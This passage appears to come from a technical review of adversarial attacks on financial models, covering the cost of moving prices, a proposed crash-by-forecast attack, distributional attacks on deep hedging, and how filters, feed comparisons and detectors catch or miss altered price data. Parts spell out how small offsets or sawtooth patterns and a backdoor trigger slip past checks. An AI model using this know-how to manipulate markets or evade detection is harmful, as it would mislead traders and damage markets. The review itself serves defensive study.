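| 1% | 89% | $889 million | $5.9 million |

Doubling the price move requires four times the volume and multiplies the loss by eight, whereas an attacker who alters the data feed can double a perturbation at no cost. Moves as small as those in the study by Nehemya and colleagues, about 0.025%, look affordable. A move at the 2% cap used in some later studies would require more than three days' normal volume, and trading that much would make the attacker conspicuous even if the resulting price looked normal.

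These figures are rough. Very small orders may follow a straight line instead of a square root, in which case the first row understates the volume. Using the average c for individual traders, 1.501, would cut all the volumes by about two-thirds. Researchers also disagree about why the law holds. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) presents evidence for a mechanical cause in how markets absorb orders. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) disputes a derivation that equates the average impact with the typical random movement of prices.

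Price impact also fades. *The "double" square-root law* reports that the effect of each small trade declines as the inverse square root of time, so the effect one minute after a trade would halve by the fourth minute. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) finds that prices drift back after a large order ends. An attacker who wants to hold a price up must therefore keep buying.

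A trader might hope to recover the cost by selling at the raised price. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) studied this in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, using a simulated market that favours the manipulator, because a trade ten times larger moves the price only 26% more and the impact never fades. A trader in this market can push the price up with many small purchases, then sell in a few large trades that push it down less. A learning agent found profitable strategies of this kind when volatility was moderate. At high volatility, neither the agent nor the competing method found any.

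### The argument for a self-fulfilling crash

*The Black Tuesday Attack* (Hofweber, Bergl and colleagues, 2025) argues that someone could cause a market crash with small trades in selected stocks. The trades would create real prices that lead forecasting models to predict a steep fall in an index such as the Nasdaq. Investment firms' models would make the same mistake because they were trained on similar public data. The firms would sell, in some cases automatically, and the index would fall as forecast. This would prompt more selling and leave little sign that anyone had misled the models.

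The paper presents no experiment and argues only that a well-funded attacker might succeed and that the damage could be great. The square-root law supports one part of this argument, since very small price changes can be affordable in many stocks. The other premises have weaker support.

The argument works only if one set of price changes can mislead many firms' models. Hofweber and colleagues rely mainly on research showing that attacks transfer between models trained on similar data. In the experiments of Goldblum and colleagues, attacks transferred to a different type of model between 11.9% and 40.5% of the time, even though all the models used the same inputs and predicted the same stock ten seconds ahead. Nehemya and colleagues reported much higher rates, but their models also shared inputs. Real firms use different data and forecast anywhere from milliseconds to months ahead. Neither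 group attacked a forecast of an index by altering a few of its stocks.

Firms would also have to respond in the same direction. Some models forecast a recovery after a fall, as those of Goldblum and colleagues did, and would recommend buying. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that buyers might reverse a crash once they recognised the cause, but argue that the attack would be hard to detect. However, buyers only need to think that shares have become cheap, whether or not they detect the attack.

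Even if every firm sold, the fall would not necessarily keep growing. Suppose each 1% fall prompts enough selling to cause another 0.5%. An initial fall of 0.2% would then grow to a total of 0.4% and stop. It would keep growing only if each fall caused another at least as large. The square-root law makes this less likely in ordinary conditions, because twice as much selling moves the price by only about 1.4 times as much. But the law describes averages and may fail in a panic, when buyers withdraw their orders.

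The attacker must also produce the planned prices while others trade. Suppose ten stocks, each with an annual volatility of 20%, have reached their target prices. If the attacker does nothing for a minute, each stock has about a 30% chance of still being within 0.025% of its target. If the stocks move independently, the chance that all ten are still that close is about one in 140,000. The attacker would have to keep trading to correct these movements, and the effect of each trade would be uncertain. *Why is the estimation of metaorder impact with public market data* (2025) explains that other price movements are so large that researchers must average a huge number of cases to measure how prices behave after a large order.

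Hofweber and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest adjusting the plan as prices change, or retrying until an attempt succeeds. They also mention universal patterns, which would not need exact prices, but expect these to be less effective. No experiment has tested either approach on an index. Repeated attempts would also multiply the cost and add orders to the exchange's records, where investigators could look for accounts that traded the same group of stocks each time.

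## Limits on whole distributions of prices, for hedging models

A hedging model, unlike a forecasting model, needs a trading rule for any path the price might take, and it usually learns that rule from thousands of simulated paths. If the market later behaves differently from the simulation, the rule can fail even if nobody has altered any data. Researchers test this weakness by letting an adversary change the whole distribution of paths, up to a set distance from the original.

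### Hedging one option

Suppose a bank sells a call option for $2. The buyer may purchase one share from the bank for $100 on a set date, so the bank loses $5 if the price is then $105 and nothing if it is below $100. To offset this risk, the bank holds some of the shares itself. Its profit is

profit = p₀ + Σ hₜ · (Sₜ₊₁ − Sₜ) − payout

where p₀ is the $2 premium, Sₜ is the share price at step t and hₜ is the number of shares the bank holds until the next step. Say it starts with half a share, then moves to 0.8 if the price has risen to $103 and to 0.2 if it has fallen to $97.

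| Price path | Gain in step 1 | Gain in step 2 | Payout | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100, $103, $105 | +$1.50 | +$1.60 | $5.00 | +$0.10 |
| $100, $97, $105 | −$1.50 | +$1.60 | $5.00 | −$2.90 |

Both paths end at $105, but the second costs the bank $3 more because the price swung further on the way.

In deep hedging, a neural network chooses hₜ at each step from the information available so far. Training minimises a measure of risk over all the paths simulated from an assumed market model, such as the Heston model, in which volatility varies randomly around a long-run level. One common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss in a chosen share of outcomes, such as the worst 5%.

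### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance between two sets of paths is the smallest average distance by which someone would have to move the paths in one set to produce the other. In symbols,

W(μ, η) = smallest value, over all ways of matching the paths, of (average of d(X, X̂)ᵖ)^(1/p)

Here μ and η are the two distributions, X and X̂ are matched paths, and d is the distance between X and X̂. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (He, Sutter and Gonon, 2025) defines d as the largest price difference on any date. The exponent p determines how heavily large moves count.

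The table shows two ways of moving four simulated paths. The paths are far enough apart that matching each one with its own altered version requires the least total movement.

| | Even change | Concentrated change |
|---|---|---|
| Paths 1 to 3 | $0.20 each | $0 |
| Path 4 | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Distance with p = 1 | $0.20 | $0.10 |
| Distance with p = 2 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Largest move of any path | $0.20 | $0.40 |

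The adversary may choose any distribution within a radius ε of the original. With p = 2 and a radius of $0.20, both changes are allowed, whereas a cap of $0.20 on every path would rule out the concentrated one. In a set of 100,000 paths, the same radius would let one path move by $63 if the others did not move. As p increases, the largest move contributes more to the distance, and in the limit the radius becomes an ordinary cap on each path.

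A distribution also doesn't depend on the order of its paths. Swapping two very different paths leaves the distribution unchanged and so uses none of the allowed change, but under a cap on each path it would count as two large changes.

### Attacks on a deep hedging model

He and colleagues' basic attack is a version of FGSM that gives each path its own cap:

X̂ₙ = Xₙ + ε · sign(gₙ) · (‖gₙ‖ / Υ)^(q−1)

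Here gₙ is the loss gradient for path n, ‖gₙ‖ is the sum of its absolute values, and Υ is an average of these sums over all paths. The exponent q satisfies 1/p + 1/q = 1. With p = 2, each path moves in proportion to its sensitivity. If one of two paths is three times as sensitive as the other, it moves by 1.34ε and the other moves by 0.45ε. A stronger version takes 20 smaller steps and adjusts the size and direction of each path's change separately.

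The table gives the CVaR of a standard network in the Heston market when the stronger attack changes only share prices.

| Radius | Loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.93 | |
| 0.01 | 1.96 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 2.14 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.45 | 27% |
| 0.3 | 4.58 | 137% |
| 0.5 | 8.07 | 319% |

If prices started near $100, as the published covariances suggest, a radius of 0.1 is about 0.1% of the price, or roughly a tenth of a normal daily move. The percentages probably understate the damage to the hedge because the researchers set the premium to zero, so the loss includes the cost of the option itself. With a premium of 1.70, for example, the bank's shortfall at this radius would more than triple, from 0.23 to 0.75.

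These losses show what would happen in a slightly different market, chosen to suit an adversary who sees each price path to its end before changing it. The altered prices enter the profit formula both as the network's input and as the prices at which it trades. In a feed attack, the network would read false prices but trade at real ones, so the losses do not measure the danger of such an attack.

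He and colleagues compared summary statistics of the original and altered paths instead of using a detector. At a radius of 0.01, the covariance matrices differed by 0.14, compared with a total size of about 386. Autocorrelations differed by less than 0.005 for radii below 0.1. Both comparisons use prices, not returns, so they could miss a sawtooth pattern.

A small radius does not guarantee that the change is hard to detect either, because Wasserstein distance, unlike some other distances, does not limit how well a test can tell two distributions apart. If genuine prices are always in whole cents, adding a tenth of a cent to each moves the distribution by only a tenth of a cent, but checking for fractions of a cent would perfectly separate the altered prices from the genuine ones.

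### Choosing the radius for training

The attack's main purpose is to train better hedges. In each training round, the adversary alters the simulated paths and the network trains on them. A network trained with a radius of 0.1 had a loss of 1.98 without an attack, slightly worse than the standard network's 1.93. Under an attack with a radius of 0.5, its loss was 4.32, compared with about 8 for the standard network.

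He and colleagues chose the radius that performed best on separate validation paths. When the attack changed both prices and variances, the best radius was 0.5 for 5,000 training paths and 0.005 for 100,000. A small sample can differ greatly from the distribution that produced it, so the network benefits from training against larger shifts. With 5,000 paths, adversarial training reduced the average loss on new paths from 6.21 to 2.86, but with 100,000 it made almost no difference (1.950 and 1.947).

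The researchers also tested hedges on real prices of Apple, Amazon, Berkshire Hathaway, Google and Microsoft. They fitted a market model to daily prices from September 2008 to 8 March 2020 and trained networks on its simulated paths. One training scheme used fixed parameters estimated from the last 250 days. The other drew parameters at random from ranges covering 26 estimates over the whole period. The hedged option paid out if the average price over its life was below the starting price.

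The table gives the entropic risk of each hedge on 300 overlapping 30-day windows between March 2020 and September 2021. Entropic risk penalises large losses exponentially, and lower values are better.

| Stock | Fixed, standard | Fixed, adversarial | Ranges, standard | Ranges, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.292 | 0.252 | 0.305 | 0.308 |
| Amazon | 0.297 | 0.241 | 0.301 | 0.315 |
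| Berkshire Hathaway | 0.199 | 0.169 | 0.241 | 0.244 |
| Google | 0.261 | 0.240 | 0.380 | 0.397 |
| Microsoft | 0.327 | 0.189 | 0.269 | 0.278 |

Adversarial training reduced risk by 8% to 42% with fixed parameters but slightly increased it with parameter ranges. Training with ranges helped in three of five cases when tested on a single real path per stock, starting on 9 March 2020. The researchers suggest that ranges based on old data can fit a hedge to conditions that no longer apply. The 300 windows overlap heavily and cover only about a dozen separate 30-day periods, so they provide much less evidence than 300 independent windows would.

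These real-price tests had no validation data. The researchers averaged the results over radii of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1, which are 0.3% to 1% of the rescaled starting price of 10.

### Changing the frequency of paths

A market can also change because familiar kinds of days become more common. Schneider, Looser and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Deep Hedging in Nonstationary Markets*, a paper dated 7 October 2026, give the adversary a separate budget for this. The adversary can move paths within a Wasserstein budget ε and change their probabilities within a budget τ, which the experiments measure as

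Σ ŵₙ · ln(ŵₙ / wₙ) ≤ τ

where wₙ and ŵₙ are the original and altered probabilities. Raising one of four equally likely paths from 25% to 40% and lowering the others to 20% uses 0.054 of this budget.

For small budgets, the worst loss the adversary can cause is approximately

average loss + ε · Υ + √(2τ) · (standard deviation of losses across paths)

Moving price paths does the most harm when the loss is sensitive to small price changes, while changing their probabilities does the most harm when the loss is far larger on some paths than on others. If the loss is the same on every path, changing the probabilities does no harm.

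The researchers tested this in a Heston market whose long-run volatility rose from 20% to 40% over eight blocks of simulated paths. They trained on the first five blocks, used the sixth to choose the budgets, and tested on the last two. The table gives the average of the worst 5% of losses in the final block.

| Training | ε | τ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | | | 8.99 |
| Changed probabilities | | 1.00 | 8.13 |
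| Moved paths | 0.20 | | 7.81 |
| Both | 0.30 | 0.60 | 7.27 |
| Both, with more weight on recent blocks | 0.40 | 1.00 | 7.22 |

In a market that did not change, moving only the paths worked best, but the improvement was just 2.4%. The chosen probability budgets were large. With τ = 0.60, the adversary's weights were so uneven that 4,000 paths carried as much information as 691 equally weighted ones.

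For the market-data test, Schneider and colleagues used the same five stocks as He and colleagues. They fitted separate models to prices from September 2008 to 2019 for training, 2020 to 2023 for choosing the budgets, and 2024 to 2025 for testing. They simulated the test paths from the fitted models rather than using real price histories. One training scheme kept the last set of parameters from the training period, while the other drew a complete set from past estimates at each step.

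In all ten combinations of stock and scheme, training with both budgets beat training with either one alone. It beat standard training in six cases, by 1% to 11%. In three others, training without an attack did best in validation, and in the last, Berkshire Hathaway with fixed parameters, the attack made the hedge slightly worse.

Moving paths alone did worse than standard training in nine of the ten cases, although it had helped all five stocks with fixed parameters in He and colleagues' test. The cause is unclear, because the studies used different options, fitting methods and attack procedures. The calmer markets of 2024 and 2025 left a cautious hedge with less to protect against, but this does not seem to be the full explanation, because moving paths also did worse with fixed parameters on the 2020 to 2023 models, which cover the pandemic.

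Schneider and colleagues derive a radius large enough to include the next period's distribution with a stated probability, assuming a limit on how fast the market changes. In their experiments, however, they chose both adversarial budgets by validation. They did not test whether a detector could recognise the altered paths.

### Mahalanobis distance and stress tests

Banks used a related method before deep hedging existed. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009), in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*, search for the worst loss among all scenarios within a given Mahalanobis distance of normal conditions. This distance is

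D(x) = √( (x − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m) )

where x lists the changes in the scenario, m lists their averages, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each asset varies and how the assets move together.

Take two stocks that each have a daily volatility of 1%, an average return of zero and a correlation of 0.8. If z₁ and z₂ are their returns in standard deviations, the formula becomes

D² = (z₁² − 2 · 0.8 · z₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − 0.8²)

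| Scenario | D | Chance of a day at least this far from normal |
|---|---|---|
| Both fall 2% | 2.1 | 1 in 9 |
| One falls 2%, the other rises 2% | 6.3 | 1 in 485 million |
| One falls 2%, the other stays the same | 3.3 | 1 in 260 |
| One falls 2%, the other falls 1.6% | 2.0 | 1 in 7 |

A cap of 2% on each stock would allow all four scenarios, while a cap of D = 3 allows only the two in which both stocks fall. The chances are based on normally distributed returns. Heavy tails would make the extreme scenarios more likely, but a move against the correlation would still be much rarer than one that follows it.

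The last two rows illustrate a result from the 2009 paper. When a stress test specifies changes in only some assets, the most plausible scenario gives the others their expected changes, given the specified ones. Here, that means a fall of 1.6% for the other stock. Leaving that stock unchanged makes the scenario less plausible, even though it may look cautious.

The choice of distance also changes the worst loss. With D capped at 3, someone who owns $100 of each stock can lose at most $5.69. Someone who owns $100 of one and has sold short $100 of the other can lose at most $1.90, because the stocks usually move together. With a separate 3% cap on each stock instead, either portfolio could lose up to $6.

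Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual one scenario is under a distribution that the bank assumes is correct. A Wasserstein radius allows for error in the distribution itself. If the true correlation were 0.2, the scenario in which the stocks move 2% in opposite directions would have a distance of only 3.2, but a stress test that assumed a correlation of 0.8 would have excluded it.

### Likely enough to prepare for, or hard enough to notice

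Risk managers call a scenario plausible if it is likely enough to prepare for, but for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, a plausible change is one that observers will not notice. Everyone noticed when US share prices fell by about 12% on 16 March 2020, but any hedge should be able to survive such a fall. A sawtooth pattern of a few hundredths of a percent in one trader's data feed might escape notice, but a bank has little reason to include it in its market scenarios.

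Real changes in the market can be easy to detect. Schneider and colleagues compared each stock's returns in 2024 and 2025 with those from the training period, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest difference between two cumulative distributions. The difference was clear for Google (p < 0.001) but not for Microsoft (p = 0.68). A hedge should allow for shifts like Google's, but an attacker trying to evade statistical tests would have to make smaller ones. A radius that gives good hedges on validation data may therefore be far too large for a hidden attack.

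In *Bayesian Robust Financial Trading with Adversarial Synthetic Market Data*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to combine the two meanings. They trained a generator to produce synthetic market data from 46 economic indicators, such as interest rates. An adversary disturbs the indicators to reduce a trading agent's profit, while the agent estimates the hidden state of the market from what it observes. The researchers want the disturbance to be too subtle for the agent to notice. However, the adversary's stated objective is only to minimise the agent's expected return. A fixed factor ε scales the disturbance, and there is no separate penalty for being noticed.

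Xia and colleagues tested the agent on nine exchange-traded funds from 2021 to 2024, including funds that track US shares, metals and currencies. It had the highest annual return on seven of them. When they replaced the adversary with random noise, returns fell on all nine, for example from 12.3% to 7.2% on a fund that tracks the S&P 500. Choosing the disturbances deliberately therefore seems to have improved the training, but the higher returns are not evidence that the disturbances were hard to notice.

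## What statistical checks catch

Market data pass through several checks before a trader acts on them. The exchange limits the prices at which trades can happen, and the trader's software removes values that look like mistakes. Some traders may also compare data from several suppliers or run a trained detector. The first two checks are mainly meant to catch accidents, which tend to change prices by much more than a few hundredths of a percent.

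### Exchange limits

Many exchanges stop a stock from trading outside a price band, usually set as a percentage above and below a reference price that moves with the market. Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards if the price was clearly wrong. Both rules apply only to large moves, because small ones happen constantly in ordinary trading.

If the band is 5% on either side of $100, a change of 2.5 cents, the typical size for a stock at this price in the one-minute attack by Nehemya and colleagues, covers one two-hundredth of the distance to the limit. The 2% changes in some later studies also stay well inside the band. An attacker who places real orders would probably run out of money before moving the price to the limit. The square-root law, with the average coefficient that Sato and Kanazawa measured in Tokyo (0.842), implies that raising the price of a stock with 20% annual volatility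 by 5% would require buying about 22 days' normal trading volume.

A trader can use price bands to check a data feed, since a recorded price outside the band is probably wrong. The bands do not prevent an attack on the feed, because they restrict trades and the attacker changes only the record of those trades.

Other safeguards cover the whole market. After the crashes of October 1987 and 1989, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) introduced circuit breakers, which slow or stop trading when volatility is high. Brownlees and Gallo (2006), in *Financial Econometric Analysis at Ultra–High Frequency*, describe these rules and the detailed records that the exchange sold to researchers. The NYSE did not guarantee the accuracy of the data. Its trade records had a field for corrections, but a later correction does not help a model that has already traded on the wrong price. Its quote records had no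 information on quality.

### Rolling filters

Traders and researchers therefore have to clean the data themselves. Brownlees and Gallo print six quotes for General Electric from a four-second period on 21 March 2002. The seller asks between $37.71 and $37.90 in five of them and $75.40 in the other, exactly twice the $37.70 at which the stock was trading. The $75.40 quote may have been an error or an offer that nobody expected to fill, but including it raises the average asking price to $44.08.

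Such records also distort later analysis. In the published version of the paper, the researchers report that wrong ticks (individual market records) make large price movements appear closer together in time. Their estimates depended more on whether they cleaned the data than on which filter they used.

Quantpedia's *Working with High-Frequency Tick Data* recommends Brownlees and Gallo's method, which uses rolling confidence intervals to compare each tick with those closest to it. A simple filter of this kind keeps a price pᵢ if

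|pᵢ − mᵢ| ≤ k · sᵢ + γ

Here mᵢ and sᵢ are the mean and standard deviation of the neighbouring prices, and k is the number of standard deviations the filter allows. The small constant γ prevents the filter from rejecting a one-cent move after a run of identical prices, when sᵢ is zero.

Suppose the five prices before a tick are $100.00, $100.02, $99.99, $100.01 and $100.03, and the five after it are $100.02, $100.00, $100.04, $100.01 and $99.98. The ten prices have a mean of $100.01 and a standard deviation of 1.8 cents. With k = 3 and γ = 1 cent, the filter keeps the tick if its price is within 6.5 cents of the mean.

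| Case | Price | Local mean | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine price | $100.02 | $100.01 | 1 cent | Passes |
| Last two digits swapped | $100.20 | $100.01 | 19 cents | Fails |
| This price raised by 2.5 cents | $100.045 | $100.01 | 3.5 cents | Passes |
| All prices raised by 2.5 cents | $100.045 | $100.035 | 1 cent | Passes |

The constant offset passes because the local mean moves with it. Once all the neighbouring prices include it, an offset of any size would pass, even $5.

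The start of a $5 offset is easier to catch, but only briefly. A live system has no later prices, so suppose it compares each price with the previous ten. The first altered price is far outside the limit and fails. But if the system leaves that price in the window, the standard deviation rises to $1.58 and the limit to $4.75. The next altered price is $4.50 from the new mean, so it passes.

Removing rejected prices from the window would solve this problem but create another, because the filter would then go on rejecting genuine prices after a real jump, such as one that follows company news. A compromise is to replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with the median distance from it:

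|pᵢ − medianᵢ| ≤ k · (median distance from medianᵢ) + γ

A few extreme values hardly affect either median. With ten earlier prices in the window, this filter would reject the first five altered prices and accept the sixth.

A stricter limit would catch smaller changes but cause more false alarms. In the example, 2.5 cents is about 1.4 standard deviations, so the filter would need a limit of about that size to reject half of the prices that an attacker had individually raised by 2.5 cents. If genuine deviations follow a normal distribution, that limit would also reject about 17% of genuine prices, while a limit of three standard deviations would reject 0.27%, or about one of the 390 one-minute records in a trading day.

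The right limit also varies between stocks. Verousis and ap Gwilym (2010), in *An improved algorithm for cleaning Ultra High-Frequency data*, argue that a filter must allow for the minimum price step, the price level, volatility and the distribution of returns. They found that earlier work usually considered only the distribution and could remove too much genuine data. Quantpedia also warns against removing too much and suggests assuming that fewer than 2% of ticks are errors. That assumption may be sensible for accidental errors, but an attacker can alter every price, and a filter that rejected them all would leave the trader with no data.

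### Comparing data sources

A rolling filter compares each price with its neighbours, so it misses a constant offset added to every price. Comparing the data with a copy that someone else received can reveal the offset.

Clock differences between price feeds can hide a small alteration in any one price, but a trader can detect it by averaging many comparisons. For a stock with 20% annual volatility, a ten-second difference between two feeds produces price mismatches with a standard deviation of about 0.026%. A constant offset of 0.025% is unremarkable in one comparison, but averaged over 25 comparisons made a minute apart, it is nearly five standard errors from zero.

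A sawtooth that alternates between +0.025% and −0.025% would almost disappear from that average, but it would nearly double the average squared mismatch. If the mismatches are independent and normally distributed, chance would produce such a rise over 25 minutes less than once in 200 times. To detect the rise, though, the trader must know the usual size of the mismatches, and a model that forecasts five minutes ahead could make five trades in those 25 minutes.

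The comparison must also use the same kind of price from the same market. In the General Electric records, offers displayed by different venues within one second ranged from $37.71 to $37.90, even without the $75.40 quote. That 0.5% difference is about 20 times as large as the one-minute attack. Trade prices over about three seconds differed by only one cent, but one cent on a $38 stock is about 0.026%, roughly the size of the attack. Brownlees and Gallo also warn that records can be out of order and that trades involving brokers on the exchange floor reached the data late. Electronic trading has changed since 2006, but a trader still has to match the records before comparing prices.

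When two feeds disagree, the trader knows that something is wrong but not which feed to trust. With a third feed, the trader can accept the price that two of them share, provided the feeds are independent. If two brokers buy their data from the same supplier and an attacker alters the data there, their feeds will match and the trader will reject the accurate one. Similarly, a dishonest broker may send two customers the same false prices.

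Comparing data feeds also fails against order-based attacks, because the attacker's orders appear in every accurate feed. Even when the attack is on a feed, Nehemya and colleagues expect some traders to accept the risk rather than pay for more data or slow their systems.

### Detectors trained on known attacks

A trader with only one price feed might train a detector to recognise altered data. Nehemya and colleagues tested this under conditions that strongly favoured the defender, who knew the exact perturbation, the data used to compute it and the share of altered windows in the test. The attacker could not change the perturbation to avoid the detector.

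The researchers computed the perturbation from 120 windows, added it to only about 12 of them (10%), and then trained two detectors on all 120. Each weekly test set also contained 10% altered data.

One detector used k-nearest neighbours, which gives each window of data the most common label among the most similar training windows. It failed to find the altered windows. The other, a neural network, found more of them but raised so many false alarms that the researchers considered it unreliable. Both became less accurate over the following weeks, so a trader would have to retrain them regularly.

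The researchers suggest that a detector must learn how the market normally behaves, which is also the difficult part of forecasting. The nearest-neighbour method may simply have failed because a 0.025% change is small compared with the ordinary differences between windows, so an altered window's nearest neighbours may just be those with similar market conditions. Only a tenth of the training windows were altered, so if the method used a majority vote among five neighbours and the alteration did not affect which ones it chose, it would recognise less than 1% of altered windows.

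Twelve altered examples are also very few for a neural network. A test built around the known pattern might have done better, so the results do not show that the perturbation is undetectable.

*Targeted Manipulation* reports another test, in which Luszczynski trained a four-layer convolutional network to tell genuine series from altered ones. The slope attacks were capped at 2%. Specificity is the share of one class, the "negatives", that a detector labels correctly.

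| Attack | Accuracy | Specificity | Correct in the other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Slope Attack | 52.1% | 27.8% | 76.4% |
| Least-Squares Slope Attack | 56.3% | 26.4% | 86.1% |
| Generated series | 92.8% | 92.7% | 93.0% |

The last column is calculated assuming equal numbers of genuine and altered series. The paper's values for Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, fit this assumption.

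Luszczynski does not state whether the negative class is the genuine or the altered series. If it is the genuine series, the detector caught 76% of the General Slope attacks but also flagged 72% of genuine series. If it is the altered series, the detector caught only 28% of attacks and flagged 24% of genuine series. Either way, it flagged altered series only about four percentage points more often than genuine ones. For the Least-Squares Slope Attack, the difference was 12.5 points.

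This is a poor detector, but its low specificity does not prove that the attacks are undetectable, because specificity depends partly on how readily a detector raises an alarm. A detector that never raised an alarm would have a specificity of 100% but miss every attack.

The test was probably small too, since the percentages fit 72 genuine and 72 altered series, one pair for each test stock. With 144 series, the standard error of the accuracy is about four percentage points, so both slope results are consistent with either guessing or an accuracy of 60%. Luszczynski reports no test based on a simple statistic such as the volatility of returns, which an alternating pattern under a 2% cap would more than double.

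The 93% accuracy on generated series is much better, but it might still be too low in practice because attacks are presumably rare. If an attacker altered one series in 1,000, a detector that misclassified 7% of both altered and unaltered series would raise about 75 false alarms for every attack it found.

### Detectors trained only on normal data

A real defender is unlikely to have examples of the attack, but can instead train a detector on genuine data and have it flag anything unusual. In *BadTime*, Xiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested two such detectors, USAD and GDN, on data that included exchange rates.

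Their attack is a backdoor, in which the attacker controls the model's training and teaches it to produce a chosen forecast whenever a short pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. This requires far more access than an attack on a finished model, but the trigger still has to pass the detector. The researchers built the trigger from segments of real data, then adjusted it with penalties for abrupt changes and for values outside the historical range. The trigger altered 14 time steps in each of two variables.

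For comparison, they also shifted the data at the same positions by three standard deviations. The table gives the results for exchange rates, with the trigger figures averaged over six forecasting models. The ranking score is the chance that the detector rates an altered window more suspicious than a genuine one, and guessing would score 0.50. The other columns give the share of altered windows caught at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

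| Detector | Trigger: ranking score | Trigger: caught | Large shift: ranking score | Large shift: caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USAD | 0.49 | 5.6% | 0.84 | 57.3% |
| GDN | 0.51 | 5.8% | 0.94 | 4.4% |

Both detectors were close to guessing on the trigger. The large shift is a useful control because it shows they could recognise some unusual data. USAD caught more than half of the large shifts.

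GDN usually rated shifted windows as more suspicious than genuine ones, but at the threshold that falsely flags 5% of genuine windows, it caught only 4.4% of the shifted ones. A good ranking score therefore does not guarantee that a detector will be useful to a trader who can tolerate only a few false alarms.

### Forecasting models as detectors

Large pretrained forecasting models offer another way to define normal data. A detector can compare each new value with the model's forecast and raise an alarm when the difference is too large. In *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models*, Anand, Nguyen and Pappas (2026) tested this idea on sensor readings from two simulated control systems, a spring and a power grid.

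Their first detector predicted the readings from a mathematical model of the system. An attacker who knows that model can calculate false readings that hardly raise the alarm rate. The second detector used forecasts from TimesFM, Google's general time-series model, without any knowledge of the system. Both calculated

g = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

where r lists the differences between the readings and the forecasts, and Σ is the covariance matrix of these differences in clean data. This is the square of a Mahalanobis distance, the measure banks have used in stress tests. The detector raises an alarm when g exceeds a threshold.

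On the spring, the researchers set both detectors' thresholds to give a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. The TimesFM detector achieved this rate, while the first detector reached 2.8%. TimesFM also detected attacks that the researchers designed to pass the first detector, including those in all ten power-grid trials. Its false-alarm rate on the grid was slightly higher than intended, which the researchers attribute to a short period of clean data.

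They also let an attacker query the second detector and search for changes that would pass both. In ten trials on the spring, the attack's average effect on the estimated state fell from 0.637 to 0.007. The search used only 20 rounds of refinement, so a longer search might preserve more of the effect.

These results may not carry over to prices, because a spring is much easier to predict. The simulation's measurement noise had a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with an initial displacement of 1. The best simple forecast of a price one minute ahead is often the last price, so the forecast error is about as large as normal volatility over that minute. For a stock with 20% annual volatility, changing one price by 0.025% shifts the error by about 0.4 standard deviations.

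If the threshold is set for 0.5% false alarms and errors are normally distributed, that shift would raise the chance of an alarm to only about 0.9%. A sawtooth of the same size would shift each error by 0.8 standard deviations and raise the chance to about 2%. A constant offset would affect only the first error, because each later forecast would start from a price altered by the same amount.

Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, split an input window into shorter series, for example by separating the odd and even time steps, and run the forecasting model on each. Forecasts from genuine data should agree, but a perturbation optimised for the full window may affect each shorter series differently. The method flags the input when the correlation between the forecasts falls below a threshold set on clean data.

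The researchers tested three large forecasting models on three energy datasets. In the main tests, the detector missed 0% to 8.7% of attacks and had false-alarm rates of 0% to 7.2%. With TimesFM and one dataset, it missed at most 1% of attacks that used the model's gradients, including FGSM. To simulate an adaptive attacker, the researchers altered only 40% of the time steps. The detector missed 1% of these attacks, with a false-alarm rate of 5.8%.

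Energy use has strong daily patterns, so half the readings can be enough to forecast the general shape of the next day's use. Forecasts from two halves of a price series might agree less even without an attack, which would force the trader to set a lower threshold.

Constant differences between two series also don't affect their correlation. Separating the odd and even steps of a perfect sawtooth gives one series that is slightly too high throughout and one that is slightly too low. If the model's forecasts shift by the same amounts, their correlation will not change. Other ways of splitting the window could avoid this weakness.

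### Retraining the forecasting model

A trader can try to make the model less sensitive to altered data instead of detecting the alterations. In adversarial retraining, the trader adds altered examples to the training data with their original correct labels. This adds no computation when the model trades, which matters for fast systems.

Nehemya and colleagues retrained their model on the exact perturbation used in the attack. When altered examples made up 40% of the retraining data, the fooling rate fell from more than 90% to about 70%. Accuracy on genuine data also fell, from almost 70% to slightly below 60%.

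Relative to the baseline of about 50% for both figures, retraining removed roughly half of the attack's effect and half of the model's forecasting advantage. The researchers conclude that the method is unsuitable for trading.

The attack may exploit the same small movements that the model needs for its forecasts. If a change of 0.4 standard deviations can be either a useful signal or an alteration, a model that learns to ignore such changes will lose information. Retraining did less harm to the hedging model of He and colleagues, which performed only slightly worse on unaltered paths after adversarial training with a radius of 0.1. However, that model's task was to limit losses, not to predict the direction of the next price movement.

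Retraining can also be impractical. Luszczynski did not retrain his forecasting model because it used prices as both inputs and targets in overlapping windows. To pair altered inputs with real future prices, he would have needed a separate file for every 100-day segment of ten years of data on more than 300 stocks.

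## What human observers notice

Automated checks miss many small changes, and the designers of attacks often assume that people would miss them too.

### The claims in the attack papers

Gallagher and colleagues begin their paper by warning that changes imperceptible to humans can alter an AI system's decisions. They justify both of their caps on the size of a change by how it would look to people, and expect even a change at the larger cap to "still be viewed as a normal price movement by human observers".

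Goldblum and colleagues plot an order book before and after an attack and describe the difference in the caption as "not noticeable here". They add that a human could not tell the two apart, because the attacker's orders are so small compared with the rest of the book.

Neither group reports a test with human participants, and their claims are about different tasks. Gallagher and colleagues had in mind someone who sees only the altered prices and judges whether they look normal. Goldblum and colleagues make the stricter claim that even a person with both versions would see no difference. A false $5 rise in a stock that often moves by $5 could look normal on its own, but a person comparing the two charts side by side would notice it.

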